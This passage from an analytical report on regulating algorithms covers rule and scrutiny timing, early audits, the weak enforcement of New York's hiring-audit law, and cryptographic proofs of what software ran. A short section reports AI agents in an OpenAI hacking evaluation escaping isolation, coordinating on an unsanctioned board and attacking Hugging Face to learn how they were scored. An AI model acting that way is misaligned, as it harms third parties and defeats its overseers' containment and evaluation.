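| None before launch, fault stopped after 3 months | 600 |
| Test before launch, missed faults stopped after 3 months | 180 |

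On these numbers, monitoring that stops the fault within four and a half months does at least as well as the prior test. That comparison treats all refusals as equally bad. If a single refusal can cause a family to lose its home, even 600 may be unacceptable, and the agency has a reason to pay for both checks.

Testing before deployment delays useful systems. Suppose the test takes two months, and 500 people a month would get their benefits sooner under a sound system than under the old procedure. Testing then makes 1,000 people wait longer. If only one system in ten has the fault, testing prevents an average of 210 wrongful refusals per system, but it delays all ten. Whether testing is worthwhile depends on how harmful a late payment is compared with a wrongful refusal. It is probably worthwhile for benefits, but not for a system that recommends films.

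### When rules apply and when someone checks

In *Regulating Algorithms*, Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2025) distinguish rule timing, the stage of a system's life when a rule applies, from scrutiny timing, the stage when compliance is checked. The two stages can differ.

Gillis and colleagues divide a system's life into three stages. At the pre-training stage, the developer has not yet used its data, so a rule can only set general limits, for example on the inputs or the type of model. At the pre-deployment stage, a regulator can test the trained model, but it has made no real decisions. The ex post stage begins at deployment. They reserve the label "ex-ante" for the pre-training stage and call the pre-deployment stage "ex-interim", although both come before deployment.

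| What the rule governs | Checked before training | Checked before deployment | Checked after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and methods (pre-training rule) | An authority checks the planned inputs before granting a licence | A conformity assessment confirms that the developer kept to the permitted inputs | An investigator examines the inputs after harm has appeared |
| The trained model (pre-deployment rule) | Impossible | The developer documents and reports how the model weighs its inputs | An investigator asks whether poor training caused a disparity |
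| Real outcomes (ex post rule) | Impossible | Impossible | An auditor measures the system's effects on different groups |

Three combinations are impossible because nobody can check a model or an outcome that doesn't exist yet.

In the Dutch case, data protection law already prohibited the unjustified use of nationality while the model was running. Because this rule concerned inputs, an official could have checked compliance before training, but the authority did so only after years of use. A new law that applied at an earlier stage would have made little difference unless officials also checked compliance earlier.

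American discrimination law often works similarly, in that courts look at a tool's outcomes before examining how it was developed. If an employer's screening tool selects men at a higher rate than women, the disparity triggers a review. The employer can then defend the tool with a business justification, such as that it was built to predict job performance.

### Why Gillis and colleagues favour rules on the trained model

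Gillis and colleagues see testing before deployment as the special opportunity that algorithms offer regulators. Nobody can write down in full how a human loan officer will treat future applicants, but a regulator can run a trained model on test cases before a lender uses it on anyone. Rules set before training are rigid because the regulator writes them without seeing what the data show. Outcomes depend partly on luck, which makes rules about them blunt, since a lender with a sensible model may still have many defaults in a recession.

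Their model is a game between a firm and a regulator. The firm chooses a policy f, which turns facts about a person into a decision. It has seen a training signal τ, which represents its data, when it chooses, but it doesn't know the state of the world θ in which it will use the policy. The firm's profit is Π_θ(f) and the regulator's benefit is U_θ(f). Without regulation, the firm picks the policy with the highest expected profit given τ, regardless of the effect on the regulator's benefit.

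A pre-training rule confines the firm to a fixed set of policies, F₀. A pre-deployment rule confines it to a set, F_τ, that can depend on the training data. An ex post rule lets the firm choose any policy but cuts its profit if the outcome falls outside an acceptable set, G_θ.

In their example, a lender can choose a risky policy that lends to many people, a conservative one that lends only to very safe borrowers, or an imprecise one that neither the lender nor the regulator wants. In each cell below, the first number is the lender's profit and the second is the regulator's benefit.

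| Policy | Stable economy | Unstable economy |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | 6 and 5 | 2 and −1 |
| Conservative | 4 and 2 | 1 and 2 |

There is a one-in-four chance that the training data show the economy is certain to be unstable. Otherwise the data are encouraging, and the economy has a two-in-three chance of being stable. If the data are encouraging, the regulator wants the risky policy too, because its expected benefit is 2/3 × 5 + 1/3 × (−1) = 3, compared with 2 for the conservative policy. If the data show that the economy will be unstable, the regulator wants the conservative policy, but the lender still prefers the risky one.

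The regulator can inspect the model and its training data at a cost c. Checking inputs or outcomes is free in the example.

| Regime | Lender's choice | Regulator's expected benefit | Lender's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Always risky | 2 | 4 |
| Pre-training ban on the risky policy | Always conservative | 2 | 2.5 |
| Ex post penalty that leaves the lender with −6 after a bad outcome | Always conservative | 2 | 2.5 |
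| Pre-deployment rule, checked before deployment | Risky after encouraging data, conservative after bad data | 2.75 − c | 3.75 |
| Pre-deployment rule, checked only if a risky policy meets an unstable economy | Risky after encouraging data, conservative after bad data | 2.75 − c/4 | 3.75 |

The harsh penalty fails because it deters the lender from choosing the risky policy even when the data are encouraging. The lender would expect 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × (−6) = 2 from the risky policy, compared with 3 from the conservative one. A rule about the trained model avoids this problem because a lender that followed its data can't be punished for bad luck.

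A check before deployment is better for the regulator than the first three regimes if c is below 0.75, and a check triggered by a bad outcome is better than them if c is below 3. The second check costs less because encouraging data and an unstable economy occur together only a quarter of the time (3/4 × 1/3). The lender still obeys the rule from the start because it knows breaking the rule would lead to an inspection and a penalty.

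The example supports inspections less strongly than the table suggests. Gillis and colleagues concede that a lighter ex post penalty, which leaves the lender with zero after a bad outcome, would also work. The lender would then expect 4 from the risky policy and 3 from the conservative one after encouraging data, and 0 and 1 after bad data. It would make the regulator's preferred choice in both cases, and the regulator would get the full 2.75 without inspections. Any penalty that leaves the lender with more than −3 and less than 1 after a bad outcome has this effect.

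They answer that the right penalty may not exist in other situations. If the economy could still turn out stable after bad data, a lender whose losses are limited might take the gamble. A regulator also has to know the lender's profits fairly well to set a penalty within the right range.

### When to wait for signs of harm

Waiting for harm before inspecting makes most sense when inspections are expensive, the harm is visible and repairable, and the organisation fears the penalty. An online shop that sometimes overcharges customers could meet these conditions. Gillis and colleagues recommend that even an investigation after the harm examine how the organisation built and chose its model, so that the penalty depends on its conduct and not just on whether it was unlucky.

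The Dutch tax office met almost none of these conditions. Parents could see what was happening to them, but not that a model had selected them or why. Much of the harm was irreparable. The data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, eventually issued a decision fining the finance minister €2.75 million for several breaches involving nationality data. But a ministry pays fines out of public money, so it doesn't lose profits as a lender would. The tax office also had a financial reason to be harsh, because it had to recover enough from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of its detection methods.

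Another reason to check early, which the formal model leaves out, is that a real system may do harm every month until someone stops it. In the model, the firm deploys its policy once, and a late inspection works perfectly if it deters the lender. But if deterrence fails in a real case, a later inspection means more people are harmed before it happens.

Pre-training rules are useful when inspecting a model is very expensive or when the objection is to an input itself, such as nationality. But Gillis and colleagues warn that combinations of permitted inputs can act as a proxy for a forbidden one, so the regulator may still have to test the trained model.

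Such a test works only if the regulator looks for the right thing. Because real models are complex, a regulator often sees a simplified description, such as a list of the most important inputs or the results on selected cases. In the lending example, the regulator couldn't enforce its rule if the description didn't distinguish the risky policy from the conservative one. The description wouldn't need to distinguish the conservative policy from the imprecise one, because the lender has no incentive to choose the imprecise one. To check a model before deployment, a regulator therefore needs a good idea of where the developer's interests diverge from the public's.

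### Moving the audit earlier

Defenders of auditing can accept much of the timing argument and call for earlier audits. Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, proposed that a company's own staff audit a product while their colleagues are still building it. These auditors can examine unfinished versions and recommend abandoning the product before it has any users.

Their procedure has five stages, which they illustrate with an imaginary consultancy that has two clients. One wants a tool to screen for child abuse, and the other wants a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles.

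1. **Scoping.** The auditors ask what the system is for and whom it could affect, and seek the views of independent experts and marginalised groups. A faulty photo booth would disappoint customers. A faulty screening tool could break up a family or leave a child in danger.
2. **Mapping.** They find out who is responsible for each part and interview the staff. They also start a failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering method that lists how a design could fail and what would follow. The booth might not work for some autistic people, or for people from cultures with different habits of smiling.
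3. **Collecting documents.** They gather records of the data and the model, and ask the developers to fill any gaps. The records for the booth show that only 22 per cent of the faces in its training data belong to people over 46.
4. **Testing.** They try to make the system fail, then rank each risk by its likelihood and severity.
5. **Reflection.** They compare the results with the company's principles and agree on changes with the engineers. The consultancy might retrain the smile detector on more varied faces and leave it switched off unless customers choose to use it. It might cancel the screening tool.

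Both clients in the paper are invented, so it shows how an early audit could work but not how often one prevents harm. Amazon abandoned its hiring algorithm after an internal review, which is better evidence that a company will sometimes act on what it finds.

An internal audit can take place before launch, but it is less independent. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* acknowledges that internal auditors share their employer's interests, and treats their work as one part of a larger system of checks. It also does not specify how large a difference in performance between groups is acceptable. At the Dutch tax office, internal auditors would have worked for the same organisation that needed the recovered money and that gave the data protection authority a misleading answer. An outside auditor can also work before launch, as METR did with Claude Mythos 5, but only if the developer or the law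 gives it access in time.

Raji and colleagues accept that some effects appear only in use, however early and independent the audit is. People may use a system for something its designers never intended, and the cases it handles may differ from those in its training data. In Amsterdam, the welfare fraud model's bias changed direction between the tests and the pilot. Kim also defends auditing outcomes partly because they are hard to foresee.

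The Dutch tax office built a risk model to choose which applications staff should check. In 2022, the Staatssecretaris van Financiën disclosed that the model's scores had also reached teams investigating organised fraud, and that the tax office had used them in inquiries related to terrorist financing. Four months earlier, the government had told parliament that the organised fraud investigations did not use the model. A test in 2013 could have measured the scores' accuracy for their original purpose, but it couldn't have revealed how they would later be used.

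### Harm during a test

A small trial can reveal some of these effects while few people are at risk. It also blurs the boundary between testing and use. Gillis and colleagues admit that this boundary is hard to draw when developers test a system repeatedly during development.

In July 2026, a test itself caused harm. OpenAI was evaluating the hacking abilities of AI agents, which can carry out long tasks by themselves, when some of the agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the evaluation.

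A check just before release would have come too late for Hugging Face. The evaluation was also the kind of early check that the timing argument recommends. For a hiring tool, "before deployment" roughly means "before it can hurt anyone", because the tool has no effect until an employer acts on its rankings. An agent that can break into other computers may be dangerous the first time someone runs it. A check meant to prevent that harm has to come before the evaluation and examine whether the agents can get out.

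The EU's AI Act may not apply to work done before deployment. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts evaluations like OpenAI's outside the law, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

Under the same article, the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The attack hit a real company, which is a reason to think the Act applies. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment. That definition poorly fits agents escaping from a test that was supposed to isolate them, so the lawyers' argument is hard to dismiss.

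The European Commission still seems to consider the matter open. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies. If the exemption covers these evaluations, the AI Act's checks will begin only when a model approaches the market, and other laws, such as those against hacking, will have to cover harm done before then.

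## Whether New York's audit law failed because of its audits

The objections about expertise, complexity and timing all concern faults in the audit itself. But an audit can also achieve little because the law requiring it is weak, for example if the law covers few systems or lets a company carry on as before after a bad result. New York City's Local Law 144 is a good test of this explanation because the audit it requires is about as simple as an audit can be.

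The city council passed the law in late 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, gives the main rule on its web page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. An employer may not use an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify the people the tool will assess. The auditor must have no financial stake in the employer or the tool. The law calls the auditor independent, but this is still a second-party audit because the employer normally pays for it.

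### How the audit works

Suppose 200 women and 200 men apply for a job, and a tool selects 40 of the women and 60 of the men. The selection rates are 20 per cent and 30 per cent, so the women's impact ratio is 20/30, or about 0.67.

Employers usually compare this ratio with 0.8, a threshold from the four-fifths guideline of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). The guideline treats a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Here, the tool would have had to select 48 women to reach 0.8. The EEOC has called the guideline "merely a rule of thumb", as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing the Audits*. One reason for caution is that the ratio does not account for the number of applicants. If a tool selects 4 of 20 women and 6 of 20 men, the ratio is again 0.67, but a gap of two people is often due to chance.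 With 200 in each group, chance would produce a gap in selection rates at least this large only two or three times in a hundred.

When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. Gerchick and colleagues object that employers set their own cut-offs, which may be far from the median. If a tool scores 100 women and 100 men, and half of each group lands above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 5/15, or 0.33.

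Complexity explains little of what went wrong in New York, because an auditor can calculate these ratios without understanding the model. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) call the audit technically straightforward in *Auditing Work*. They interviewed 17 experts and practitioners between July 2023 and January 2024, in a joint project of the Ada Lovelace Institute and the American research body Data & Society.

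Late auditing doesn't explain much either, because employers must have a tool audited before they use it. But a new tool has no real outcomes to measure, so the city's rules let auditors pool results from other employers that use the same tool. If there are too few results for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use "test data", which the rules define only as data that did not come from real use.

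*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules also leave the auditor to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Calculating the ratios is easy, but the auditor first has to find the right numbers.

### The search for audit reports

In the autumn of 2023, 155 students at Cornell University posed as job seekers and searched employers' websites for up to half an hour each. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask what the students had missed. Of 391 employers, 18 had published an audit report, and 13 had published a notice telling applicants about an automated tool. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York, 14 (about 5 per cent) had published a report.

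The other 95 per cent had not necessarily broken the law. An employer without a report might not use an automated tool, might believe that the law doesn't cover its tool, or might have had an audit and kept it private. An outsider can't tell which, a situation that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". They could count the employers that had complied but couldn't tell how many were required to. Most of the employers in their sample were firms that hire Cornell graduates, so the results may not apply to employers of warehouse or restaurant staff.

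Later searches didn't find many more. Gerchick and five colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, each of one tool for one type of job. Only about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, had published one. According to an industry report, more than 98 per cent of those companies use applicant-tracking software, though not all such software scores or ranks people.

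The law requires a new audit every year, but the team found a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers had replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address. The city kept no public collection of reports, so the earlier results would have been lost if the researchers hadn't saved copies.

### Employers decide whether the law applies

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Under the city's rules, a tool meets this test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

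An employer can therefore escape the law without changing its software. For example, an employer might rank applicants by combining a tool's score, a written test and an interviewer's rating. If the score counts for 40 per cent of the total and the others for 30 per cent each, the law applies and the employer needs an audit. If all three count equally, the law doesn't apply unless the employer also uses the score to overrule the other two.

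The call-centre tool eliminates 90 per cent of applicants by itself, so it ought to be covered, but its owner might still argue that a person makes the final choice. One interviewee in Groves (2024), *Code & conduct*, a policy report from the same interview project, described the loophole: "there's always a human that ultimately clicks something".

City officials knew about this risk before they finished the rules. Groves and colleagues read the 46 public comments from January 2023 and found that campaign groups had frequently asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" test, arguing that employers would use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry commenters wanted to keep it, and the city did. Several interviewees blamed lobbying by large employers and software vendors, but the comments can't show why officials kept the test.

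Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies to it, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that decision. Of the 26 employers that replied to Wright and colleagues' emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Many may have been right, but nobody outside those companies could check.

Employers also have a financial reason to publish nothing. A ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant or the EEOC bring a discrimination case. "Everybody is scared about putting anything out that's below point eight," someone who had worked at a vendor told Groves. The city's fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so one violation lasting all year would cost at most $547,500. A federal lawsuit could cost much more. Several auditors told the interviewers that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then decided not to publish the results.

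If employers hide bad results, the published ratios will make hiring tools look fairer than they are. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, although some auditors believed that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would score below that. But Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 per cent of the audits in their larger collection, so employers did publish many unfavourable results.

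The two findings can both be true because one audit can contain more than 20 ratios, covering each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. If a few low ratios are scattered across many audits, most ratios will be above 0.8, but a large share of the audits will still include a low one. Employers probably did hold back some bad results, but the published figures can't show how many.

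### Missing and invented data

In 83 per cent of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues studied, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. In several audits, the people missing this information far outnumbered those who had it. The rules require auditors to leave these people out of the calculation and report how many there were.

Leaving out applicants who did not state their sex can change the result. Suppose a tool selects 54 of 200 women and 60 of 200 men, for an impact ratio of 0.9, and another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 21.6 per cent (54 of 250) and the ratio would fall to 0.72. If the tool selected all 50 women instead, their rate would be 41.6 per cent (104 of 250) and men would be the disadvantaged group.

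Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many people were missing. If a tool selected s of the n known members of a group, and x applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between s/(n + x) and (s + x)/(n + x). For 70 per cent of the published ratios, the lower limit was below 0.8. The researchers accept that the missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28 per cent, which still leaves a lot of uncertainty in a number that employers and vendors present as evidence of fairness.

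The rules let an auditor omit from the results any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. Wright and colleagues found that auditors had left out 20 per cent of the ratios for this reason, most of them for Indigenous groups.

Gerchick and colleagues suspect that audits published by JetBlue, Pfizer and other employers of tools from the vendor HireVue repeated results from the same underlying analysis. Pooling data this way is legal, but a reader of JetBlue's report can't tell how much of it describes JetBlue's applicants.

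About 16 per cent of the reports used test data. In some of these, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores put about half of every group above the median, so with enough imaginary applicants all the ratios are close to 1, regardless of how the tool would treat real people. Other test data produced exactly equal selection rates for every group.

Auditors also made choices that the rules don't allow. An impact ratio can't be higher than 1 if the auditor divides by the highest group's rate, but 54 per cent of the audits contained at least one ratio above 1, usually because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. Some auditors guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, which the rules prohibit. One auditor described a client that had no data on sex and assumed a 50/50 split throughout, which makes the ratio 1 for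 any tool.

Some of this is bad auditing, which supports the critics who doubt auditors' expertise. A competent statistician would know that nothing can be learned about a hiring tool from random numbers. The interviewees had backgrounds ranging from software engineering to occupational psychology, and neither the law nor any professional body set a minimum standard. Some employers had another of their own departments do the audit, reasoning that this made it independent.

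Better auditors would still have struggled to get the data. Most employers lease their tools from vendors, which often hold the data an auditor needs, but the law places duties only on employers. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that getting vendors to cooperate was among the biggest obstacles to complying. Confidentiality agreements between vendors and employers were another obstacle. The city left vendors out mainly because few of them are based in New York, so a state or national law could more easily cover them.

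### A biased tool can stay in use

An employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.3 complies with Local Law 144 if it publishes that number and gives the required notices. It doesn't have to fix the tool or stop using it. The tool may violate other laws against discrimination, but a different city agency, the Commission on Human Rights, enforces the city's anti-discrimination law. Rejected applicants may have to sue.

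The law was meant to put pressure on employers through publicity. Applicants would compare audit results and avoid the worst tools, and vendors would improve their products to keep customers. For that to work, applicants have to find the reports and understand them. The Cornell students looked through 19 pages on average for an audit report and often found nothing. None of the reports they found explained the figures well enough to help someone decide whether to apply.

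Applicants may not have much choice anyway. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a right to opt out by requesting another selection process. Groves and colleagues read the law more narrowly, as requiring an employer to offer an alternative only where some other law does, for instance for an applicant with a disability. On their reading, most people who distrust the tool can only decide not to apply. Those who do get a human reviewer can't know whether that person is less biased than the tool, because the law doesn't require employers to measure reviewers' bias.

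Wright and colleagues suggest that an improved law could set a minimum impact ratio. This would give audits real consequences, but it would also give employers a stronger reason to claim exemption or choose favorable data. One interviewee said that a bad-faith auditor could easily pick rows from a client's dataset that would give excellent results. A minimum ratio would therefore require a narrower exemption, stricter rules on data, and someone to check the calculations.

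Lawmakers could instead protect employers from lawsuits based on the ratios they publish. More employers would probably publish them, but rejected applicants would lose their main practical use for the reports.

### One problem or seventeen

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025. Timko and Schmidt describe the review's methods and findings in detail in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which would benefit from stricter enforcement because it sells the audits the law requires. DCI produced about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

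The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how the companies published the results.

The Comptroller described these as potential violations, and the city has not confirmed them. But a gap this wide is strong evidence that the department's review was superficial. The 32 companies came from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, and all of them had published something, so the department was missing faults even among employers that had made some effort to comply. Neither review covered employers that had published no audit.

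A lack of technical skill in city government doesn't fully explain the poor review. According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller found that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's Office of Technology and Innovation when it assessed possible violations. Staff at that office could have helped. The department blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints.

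Waiting for complaints was unlikely to work, because applicants often don't know that a tool has assessed them. The complaint system was also faulty. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75 per cent never reached the department, and one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law.

Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave the department no power to start investigations on its own, but the Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement. The department's review of the 32 companies suggests that it could at least examine published audits without a complaint.

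The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to consult the technology office, monitor whether employers renew their audits, and sometimes interview employers or ask for a demonstration of their tools. Interviews and demonstrations could make a real difference, because an official can't judge whether a tool "substantially assists" a decision without seeing how the employer uses it. But the department refused to create a process for finding violations other than through complaints, or to fully investigate the 17 that the Comptroller had identified. Although it had done little to look for violations, it said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance.

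### What the law achieved and what changed in 2026

The law failed more because of its weak design than because of its audits. Better auditors would have avoided the random scores and impossible ratios, but they could not have made an exempt employer commission an audit or made anyone repair a biased tool. No city has run the same simple audit under stricter rules, so a stronger law might also have failed. New York's experience is a poor reason to give up on auditing, but it doesn't show that audits protect applicants.

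The law did have some effects. It gave auditors a standard calculation, which most other kinds of algorithm audit still lack. It also produced a patchy public record, without which Gerchick and colleagues could not have found the faults they did. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York, though it still used them elsewhere. A biased tool can then reject fewer people, but discrimination falls only if the human reviewers are fairer than the tool.

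Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that the law had led clients to document their tools and think about the risks. One auditor compared clients' reactions to the stages of grief, with clients first claiming they must have sent the wrong data and finally reaching acceptance. Auditors are well placed to notice such changes, but they also sell the consulting work that follows.

New York's law was still in effect in August 2026, when the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) published a briefing for employers on it and a newer Illinois law. Since 1 January 2026, amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act have prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice of its use. An Illinois employer can't comply just by publishing a bad audit result.

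The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study and a public report on how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees. If the study also establishes how many employers use tools that Local Law 144 covers, researchers will finally be able to calculate what share of those employers comply.

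## Building systems so that they can be checked

A reader of a New York bias audit can't tell whether the auditor used the right data, or whether the employer still uses the version of the tool the auditor examined. Kroll and colleagues would address problems like these at the design stage, by building systems that record evidence as they make decisions, in a form outsiders can check later.

The design work happens before deployment, but its purpose is to help courts, regulators and auditors review decisions afterwards.

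### One rule for everyone

Their main aim is procedural regularity, which means that an organisation applied one announced rule consistently in every case. The organisation must have fixed the rule before it knew the details of the cases, and anyone who has the rule and the inputs must be able to reproduce the decision. If the rule involves chance, nobody with an interest in the outcome can have controlled the random numbers.

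The second condition is needed because an agency can easily target someone with a rule it applies consistently. A corrupt tax office could guess what a critic's return will contain, write a rule that selects returns like his for investigation, and then apply that rule to everyone.

The rule doesn't have to be public. A tax office has good reason to hide which entries on a return raise suspicion, but it can fix its rule in advance and prove later that it followed the rule.

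Procedural regularity doesn't make a rule fair or lawful. An employer that rejects every applicant over 50 meets all four conditions if it does so consistently.

### Four tools

Software verification means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property whatever its inputs. A programmer can annotate the code with logical statements and prove them, write the program with tools that produce a proof along the way, or, if there are few enough possible inputs, test them all. Researchers have verified an entire operating system this way. The proof can come with the program, so that a user's computer can check it before running the program.

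Verification is expensive, and it shows only that a program matches its specification. If the specification requires the call-centre tool to mark down applicants from certain postcodes, a verified tool will reliably do so.

A cryptographic commitment lets an organisation fix the contents of a file, such as its scoring rule, without revealing them until later. The organisation computes a short string of characters from the file and a secret random key, then publishes the string. Nobody can work out the file from the string, and the organisation can't find a different file and key that produce the same string. To open the commitment, the organisation reveals the file and the key, and anyone can check that they match the string. The key stops people from guessing the contents. If the string were computed from the file alone, someone who knew that the file contained either "accept" or "reject"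 could find out which by computing the string for each word.

An organisation can still refuse to open a commitment, or claim to have lost the key. A court would then know that something was wrong but not what. Kroll and colleagues suggest that the court could punish the organisation and assume the worst about the missing file.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. The call-centre employer could publish commitments to its scoring rule (A), an applicant's data (B) and her result (C), then prove that rule A, applied to data B, gives result C. The applicant learns that the employer followed the committed rule, but doesn't see the rule. If every applicant's proof refers to the same A, the employer used one rule for all of them.

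Many current systems check long calculations with a method called sumcheck. Suppose a prover claims that h(x, y) = 3 + 2x + 5y + xy sums to 27 over the four cases in which x and y are each 0 or 1.

1. The prover adds up over y only and sends the result, q(x) = 11 + 5x. The verifier checks that q(0) + q(1) = 11 + 16 = 27.
2. The verifier picks a random value for x, say 4. Since q(4) = 31, the prover now has to show that h(4, 0) + h(4, 1) = 31.
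3. The prover sends h(4, y) = 11 + 9y. The verifier checks that 11 + 20 = 31, picks a random value for y, say 7, and gets 74.
4. The verifier checks the original formula at that one point: h(4, 7) = 3 + 8 + 35 + 28 = 74.

A prover who had claimed 28 would have to send a false line in the first step. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false line would almost certainly give a wrong value at a random point from a huge range. The prover would then have to defend another false claim. The method saves no work on four cases, but it can check a sum of a billion terms in 30 rounds. In a real proof, the value in the last step comes from data the prover committed to at the start, and random numbers mask anything that would reveal the secret.

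The remaining tool is fair random choice. A program that draws fresh random numbers each time it runs will give a different result when a reviewer reruns it. The designer can instead have it calculate all its random numbers from one recorded starting value, called a seed, so anyone with the seed can replay the decision.

Anyone who controls the random seed can control the result. An employee of an American lottery association, for example, installed software on the computer that made its random draws and used what he learned to buy winning tickets. The seed should therefore come from several sources, such as a public dice roll, a trusted outside body and the applicants. The organisation also has to fix the order of the applicants before the seed is known. Otherwise it could work out the random numbers and rearrange the applicants to get the results it wants.

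### The visa lottery

Kroll and colleagues apply these tools to the US diversity visa lottery, which they describe as it stood in 2016. Each year the State Department used it to offer permanent residence to 50,000 people from countries that send few immigrants to the United States. A computer put the applicants from each country in random order, and the department screened people from the top of each list.

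Some applicants suspected that the department favoured its friends. Such suspicion could endanger winners, since people at home might take a visa as a reward for secretly helping the United States. Programming errors and lax management also led the department to announce incorrect results in the 2012 lottery.

Publishing everything would not have settled the suspicions. The software took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could repeat a draw. Applicants also had a right to keep their applications private. The department could have published anonymous record numbers instead of names, but an official could then have assigned a winning number to a friend after the draw.

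| Stage | What the State Department would do | What this would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Long before the draw | Publish commitments to its software and to a random number of its own | It can't change either one later |
| After applications close | Publish a commitment to all the applicants' data | It can't alter the entries once it knows the seed |
| At the draw | Combine its random number with others from a public ceremony or independent organisations | The public can see that the department didn't choose the seed alone |
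| With the results | Publish a zero-knowledge proof that the committed software and data produced them | Anyone can check the draw without seeing an application |
| After a complaint | Open the commitments to a court or auditor | The reviewer can check that the software follows the immigration statute and that the data are genuine |

Anyone could verify that the department had followed its own software, but only a reviewer with access to the software could tell whether it followed the law.

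Kroll and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the redesign would not stop the department from entering invented applicants and, if one of them won, giving the visa to anyone it liked. The zero-knowledge proof would still be valid, because the software would have treated the invented entries like all the others. Research on secure electronic voting offers ways to prevent this, but they are not simple. An auditor could also contact a random sample of the people on the list to check whether they exist.

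Slow proofs need not be an obstacle for a lottery. According to *Jolt Atlas* (2026), general-purpose systems take 100,000 to 1,000,000 times as long to prove a calculation as a computer takes to do it. If the lottery software needed one second, the proof would take between 28 hours and 12 days. The department could wait that long for an annual draw, but a bank approving card payments could not.

### Proofs about learned models

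Kroll and colleagues also considered machine learning. An organisation can publish a program that tests models for some property, then prove that its secret model passes the test. In 2016 this was mostly theoretical for large models.

The most direct use is to prove which model produced an answer. A company could have one chatbot audited and then quietly serve customers a cheaper one, but a proof attached to each answer would expose the switch. Something similar has happened with American voting machines, where officials have used updated software instead of the version inspectors had certified.

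*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews how much computation such proofs require. One system takes 803 seconds to prove that a language model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) correctly processed a text of 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words). The customer can usually check a proof within seconds, so the provider does nearly all the computation.

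Proving things about even small models takes a lot of computation. In *zkComposer*, Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026) timed an existing system on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The computer took 0.095 seconds to generate a response and 147.7 seconds to prove it, about 1,560 times as long. Their method splits the proof into parts that different processors can work on at once, which makes proving up to 6.84 times faster.

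*Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four AI vendors it examined offered such proofs, and concluded that the technique needed more research before it could be used on the largest models. That conclusion may already be out of date, since Xia and colleagues list a commercial system, Attestable, that proves the output of a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens a second on a single graphics processor. That is fast enough for a company to attach proofs to an ordinary chat.

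Methods that need less computation give weaker assurance. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider of a seven-billion-parameter model commits to all of the model's intermediate results in under six milliseconds and then reveals one path through the network for checking. A full proof for the same model took 388 seconds, but the quick check can miss tampering off the revealed path. Customers can also rely on special chips that certify what software is running on the chips, if they trust the chips' makers.

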